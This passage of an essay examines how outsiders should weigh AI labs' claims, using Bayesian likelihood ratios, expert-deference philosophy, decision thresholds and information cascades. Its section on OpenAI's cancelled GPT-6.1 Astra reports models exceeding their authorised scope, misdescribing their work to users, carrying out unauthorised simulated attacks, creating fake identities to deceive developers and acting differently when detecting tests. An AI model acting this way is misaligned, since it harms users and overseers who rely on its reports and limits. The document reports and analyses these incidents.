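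Goldman points out that a colleague without separate data is still partly independent if they look for flaws in another person's reasons and find none. Imagine a sixth colleague who read the test code looking for bugs. They would agree 90% of the time if the claim is true, but only 45% of the time if it is false, because they would catch the problem half the time. Their agreement has a ratio of 2, which makes it stronger evidence than agreement from another dozen people who looked at the dashboard. It makes sense to ask each witness how they know, and whether they would have noticed if the claim were false.

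Averaging people's opinions can also give a badly wrong answer. In the original example, the lab's announcement alone would take the researcher to 50%, and so would the evaluator's review alone. Averaging gives 50%, but the announcement and review together justify 80%. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* formally proves a related result. If you would adopt either expert's probability on hearing it alone, and you think the two might disagree, you can't consistently plan to average them when you hear both.

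### More evidence or better judgement

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished database experts, who deserve deference because they have more evidence than you, from analyst experts, who deserve it because they are better at working out what the evidence shows.

A lab researcher is a database expert on the lab's own models. They know how often the lie-detection method failed, on which prompts, and after what kind of training. Whether they are also an analyst expert depends on the question. Someone who trains models for a living is probably better than most outsiders at judging whether a bug could explain the failures. But the outside researcher who invented the method may well be better at judging whether a small change would fix it. A lab researcher may have only slightly better evidence than outsiders, and no better judgement, about whether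 AI will cause mass unemployment or how governments will respond to it.

*What Do Experts Know* asks how a layperson can tell whether an expert is expressing knowledge or just an opinion. People at labs often express both in the same conversation, and one practical way to tell them apart is to ask. The same person may say "It failed on 40 of 50 prompts" and "this whole approach is finished", but the outside researcher should give the first statement much more weight.

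Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, similarly distinguishes deferring to someone's information from deferring to their judgement. In his example, he normally adopts his weather forecaster's probability of rain as his own. If the forecaster is drunk, she still has the information, but he shouldn't fully trust how she interprets it. If he has secretly been seeding the clouds, her judgement is fine but she is missing a fact, so he should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding.

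An outsider can do the same with a lab. Suppose the researcher knows that a popular version of the method's code has an error that makes it fail on long answers. The lab's staff may not know this, so the researcher can tell them and ask whether they still think the method fails. This is much better than accepting or dismissing their first answer.

When an insider has more evidence but not necessarily better judgement, it helps to ask how much the private evidence changed their estimate. Suppose an outsider thinks a method is 67% likely to fail, while an insider put the chance at 14% before seeing the lab's data and 33% afterwards. The data raised the insider's odds from 1:6 to 1:2, a factor of 3. An outsider who trusts the insider's reading of the data, and hasn't already counted it, should multiply their own odds by 3 as well, which raises their estimate from 67% to 86%. Splitting the difference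 between the two current estimates would instead lower the outsider's, because the insider's is still the lower of the two.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Often a reader faces two experts who contradict each other and doesn't know enough to judge the dispute directly. Goldman lists five sources of evidence about which one to trust:

- the arguments each gives, including their replies to each other
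- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The disagreement between METR and nostalgebraist over whether AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up is a good case for trying these out.

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate without understanding all of it, by noticing whether one side keeps answering the other's points without getting answers in return. Nostalgebraist does fairly well on this test, because METR's public reply leaves part of the objection unanswered. But METR couldn't publish its best evidence. The test favours the other side when one is bound by confidentiality, and a reader should allow for that.

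Counting supporters helps little here because METR's team looked at the same internal data and discussed it with each other, while readers persuaded by nostalgebraist's comment mostly had the same public charts. METR has stronger credentials, since several labs have trusted it with sensitive data. That trust is good evidence of competence, although labs might also prefer an evaluator they find easy to work with.

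Experts' interests can strongly affect their conclusions. Goldman cites a study in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A favourable report from a company is therefore weak evidence, while an unfavourable one is quite striking. Likewise, the researcher should take the lab's announcement more seriously if the lab sells a product that uses the lie-detection method. METR's social ties to Anthropic matter less than usual here, because it isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred.

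Sometimes nobody can tell what an expert's interests are. *Living with Ignorance* points out that having no good reason to trust someone's sincerity is different from having a good reason to distrust it. An unknown motive should bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1, but only evidence that the expert tends to say the opposite of the truth would push it below 1.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. Most people in 2000 couldn't have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands their method. Outsiders may never be able to check the causes of Anthropic's past acceleration so easily, but by late 2027 they should have a better idea of whether METR was right that no clear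 bottleneck lay ahead.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman. It accepts that novices are badly placed to settle a technical dispute themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably get them to a better justified answer either. This is a fair warning about close cases. If the five sources conflict, as they do for METR and nostalgebraist, the reader should probably stay close to undecided rather than pick a side.

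### How much to defer

The best argument for deferring strongly to lab staff is that people are bad at knowing when to make exceptions. Suppose staff are right about a type of yes-or-no question 80% of the time, an outsider is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 44% of cases, and the staff will be right in about 73% of those. An outsider who always follows the staff is right 80% of the time. An outsider who overrides the staff in a quarter of their disagreements, chosen no better than chance, is right 75% of the time. Overriding helps only if the outsider can tell which disagreements they are right about, and feeling confident is poor evidence of that.

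The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference, in which a person lets an authority's belief replace their own reasons and doesn't weigh the two together. This is close to the right policy for a narrow question about what happened in a lab's tests, because an outsider who hasn't seen the results usually has very little to weigh against the word of those who have.

The first objection is to the 80% figure. Nobody knows how often lab staff are right about whether a model is dangerous, because there are few settled cases to count. Many staff also joined a lab because they already believed AI would soon become extremely powerful, so their agreement about this partly reflects who applied for the job.

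Elga argues that complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealised circumstances. If his weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy instead of believing her. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain that you have correctly identified one.

Officials have a further reason to hold back. In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, a discussion of expert witnesses in English law, Ward (2016) argues against Zagzebski that only a weak form of deference suits a court, or any other setting where people have to justify publicly their reliance on experts. A minister who restricts a product because someone at Anthropic was worried needs reasons beyond the worry itself that other people can examine, such as that person's record and the kind of evidence they had.

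Deference also removes a check on mistakes. Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained Opus 4 because METR asked for details instead of accepting the company's first answer. If METR had deferred because Anthropic knew its own model best, the account might still be wrong.

Elga recommends a middle course between following an expert completely and ignoring them, which he calls the equal weight view. If you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races and you disagree about who won, you should think it 50% likely that you are right. If you were instead always 70% confident in yourself, then after enough disagreements you would reach the absurd conclusion that your friend was a worse judge, without having checked any results.

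The rule applies only if you consider the other person your equal, and Elga says to decide this while setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. His example is two friends who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many related questions, so neither considers the other an equal judge of this one. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will believe that lab staff are wrong about many related matters, and so will see no reason to move towards their view of the risk. A lab employee can dismiss the sceptic in the same way. Elga uses this to explain why his view doesn't force people to give up every controversial belief, but the same reasoning also lets two camps ignore each other indefinitely.

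A reader can partly avoid this by deciding whom to trust before hearing the answer. For example, a researcher might write down in advance that a particular engineer is worth believing about test results. If the engineer then reports something unwelcome, the researcher will find it harder to come up with new reasons to doubt the engineer.

### Costly acts and OpenAI's cancelled model

A lab's actions can be better evidence than its statements, because actions can be expensive. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an act can reveal private information if people who are bluffing would lose more by doing it than people who aren't. Any lab can say its model has a serious problem, but cancelling the model loses much more money if it is actually fine and would have sold well.

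On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it described its work to users, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). It had also done worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

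The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI. The news came a day before DevDay, the company's annual conference for developers, and Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. But there are several possible explanations for the decision besides concern for safety.

One is publicity. Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI had scrapped the launch to make its technology sound powerful. He replied that many people working on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. If they were, scrapping the launch was unlikely to impress them.

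Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the story with The Wall Street Journal so that developers wouldn't expect the new model at the conference. That is quite plausible, but it explains why the news came out on that Monday, not why OpenAI cancelled the model. The news could still be true even if OpenAI chose when to release it.

OpenAI may also have been protecting its business, and a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. A coding agent that goes beyond its instructions and then misdescribes what it did is dangerous and also a bad product. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways the company hadn't intended, and another incident soon after a launch would have been very embarrassing.

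So the cancellation supports some conclusions much better than others. Suppose OpenAI would cancel a model with these faults 40% of the time, and would cancel a good model and invent the faults 2% of the time. The ratio is 20, so someone who was 50% confident that the faults were real should now be about 95% confident. The cancellation is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety ahead of profit. If it does, it might cancel such a model 60% of the time, but if it doesn't, it might still do so 30% of the time because the faults would hurt sales. That ratio is only 2, so someone who was 50% confident in this claim should now be about 67% confident. (These figures are also invented.) A lab would reveal more about its priorities by cancelling a model that its customers loved but that endangered other people.

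We also can't infer much from the cancellation about the safety of the models OpenAI kept selling. Jackson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had just found GPT-6 Astra carrying out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI also didn't give up its whole investment in GPT-6.1, since it plans to build later versions on the same base model.

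### When to act

Whether to act on a claim depends on what is at stake as well as on how likely the claim is to be true. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *C* the loss from acting on it if it is false, and *L* the loss from ignoring it if it is true.

If you act, you lose *C* when the claim is false, so your expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. If you ignore the claim, you lose *L* when it is true, so your expected loss is *pL*. Acting is better when

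*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Suppose the alignment researcher could spend a month testing the method on the strongest model with downloadable weights, looking for the kind of failure the lab described. If the lab is wrong, the month is wasted, so *C* is 1. If the lab is right and the researcher ignores it, four more months will go into a method that doesn't work, so *L* is 4. The threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

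Before the lab's announcement, the researcher was exactly at this threshold, so running the test and skipping it were equally good choices. After the announcement, at 50%, the test is clearly worth running. Even the most sceptical estimate tried earlier, 18%, is only just below the threshold. There is little point in arguing about whether the true figure is 40% or 60%, because the test is worth running in either case.

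Abandoning the method completely requires more confidence. If the lab is wrong, the researcher loses a year's work, so *C* is 12 while *L* is still 4, and the threshold is 75%. The announcement alone doesn't meet that threshold, but the announcement and the evaluator's review together do, since they raise the researcher's confidence to 80%. At 50%, the researcher should run the test but not drop the method.

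The same claim can therefore justify a cheap response but not an expensive one. The costs below are invented, and only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters.

| Decision | *C* | *L* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official asks the lab for a missing figure | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The researcher tests the method for a month | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| A funder delays a grant for the method | 2 | 3 | 40% |
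| The researcher abandons the method | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| A journalist reports the claim as established fact | 9 | 1 | 90% |

*L* should include only losses that acting would prevent. If nothing the reader can do would help, *L* is zero and doing nothing is the best choice under the formula, however terrifying or likely the claim is. Waiting can also be best. If the evaluator's review is due in two weeks, the researcher loses very little by waiting until then to decide whether to abandon the method.

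The rule becomes unreliable when the stakes are enormous. If *C* is 1 and *L* is a million, the threshold is about one in a million, and nobody can judge whether a lab's warning is more likely than that to be true. Anyone could then get officials to act by making a threat sound bad enough. A drastic response might also cause a disaster of its own, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer, and the formula leaves that out unless *C* includes it. Many warnings of catastrophe are far more likely than one in a million to be true, so officials shouldn't ignore them. But they should start with actions that do little harm if the warning is false, such as demanding the logs, and use what they learn to decide about more drastic ones.

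### Information cascades

Other people will notice what the researcher does and may treat it as evidence. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this process, which they called an information cascade, can lead a whole group to make the same mistake, even if everyone in it is rational.

Suppose many researchers are deciding, one after another, whether to drop the lie-detection method. Each has privately run a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see what earlier researchers decided but not those researchers' test results. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that dropping the method is right, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own test.

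1. Ana's test suggests that the method fails, so she drops it.
2. Ben's test suggests the same, so he drops it too.
3. Chloe's test suggests that the method works. But she can infer from Ana's and Ben's decisions that they got two results the other way. Two against one leaves her 70% confident that the method fails, so she drops it.
4. Dev realises that Chloe would have dropped the method whatever her test showed, so her decision tells him nothing. He is in the same position she was, and drops it as well.

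Everyone after Dev does the same. A hundred researchers may reject the method because of two tests, and the results of all their other tests go unused.

The first two tests are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two researchers start from the same position as Ana and Ben. So the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If 101 researchers had instead published their test results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 50,000 tries.

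A cascade can break easily because so little evidence supports it. If a lab published a few good test results, later researchers would have reason to reconsider. That is less likely when the evidence comes from an unreleased model, since nobody outside the lab can run more tests.

Deferring to labs can produce the same problem even when nobody copies anyone's decisions. Suppose 20 outside researchers each think, from public evidence, that the method is 30% likely to fail, and each moves to 60% after hearing the lab's announcement. A journalist who then surveys them will find 20 experts who lean towards the lab's view and may report this as independent support, even though the survey mostly counts the lab's own opinion 20 times.

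The remedy is for the researcher to record two figures, one for how strongly they would believe the claim based only on evidence they have examined themselves, and one for how strongly they believe it after taking other people's views into account. The second figure is the right one to use when deciding what to do. The first is more useful to anyone pooling opinions, so a researcher who answers a survey should give both or make clear which one they are giving.

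Separate records also help people learn whom to trust. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* describes a simulation, based on a large set of real people's probability judgements, in which each member of a community gradually gave more weight to peers who had outperformed them. The communities learned to defer to the better judges, and did so faster when members shared what they knew about each other's reputations. Such learning would be hard in a field where everyone repeated the same secondhand opinion.

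The notes also help when a source turns out to be wrong. Suppose the lab later finds a bug in its test and withdraws the announcement. The evaluator had reviewed the same faulty data, so its agreement is no longer strong evidence either. A researcher who wrote down both likelihood ratios can divide them out and return from 80% to 20%, but one who remembers only being fairly sure that the method fails may keep believing it for years.
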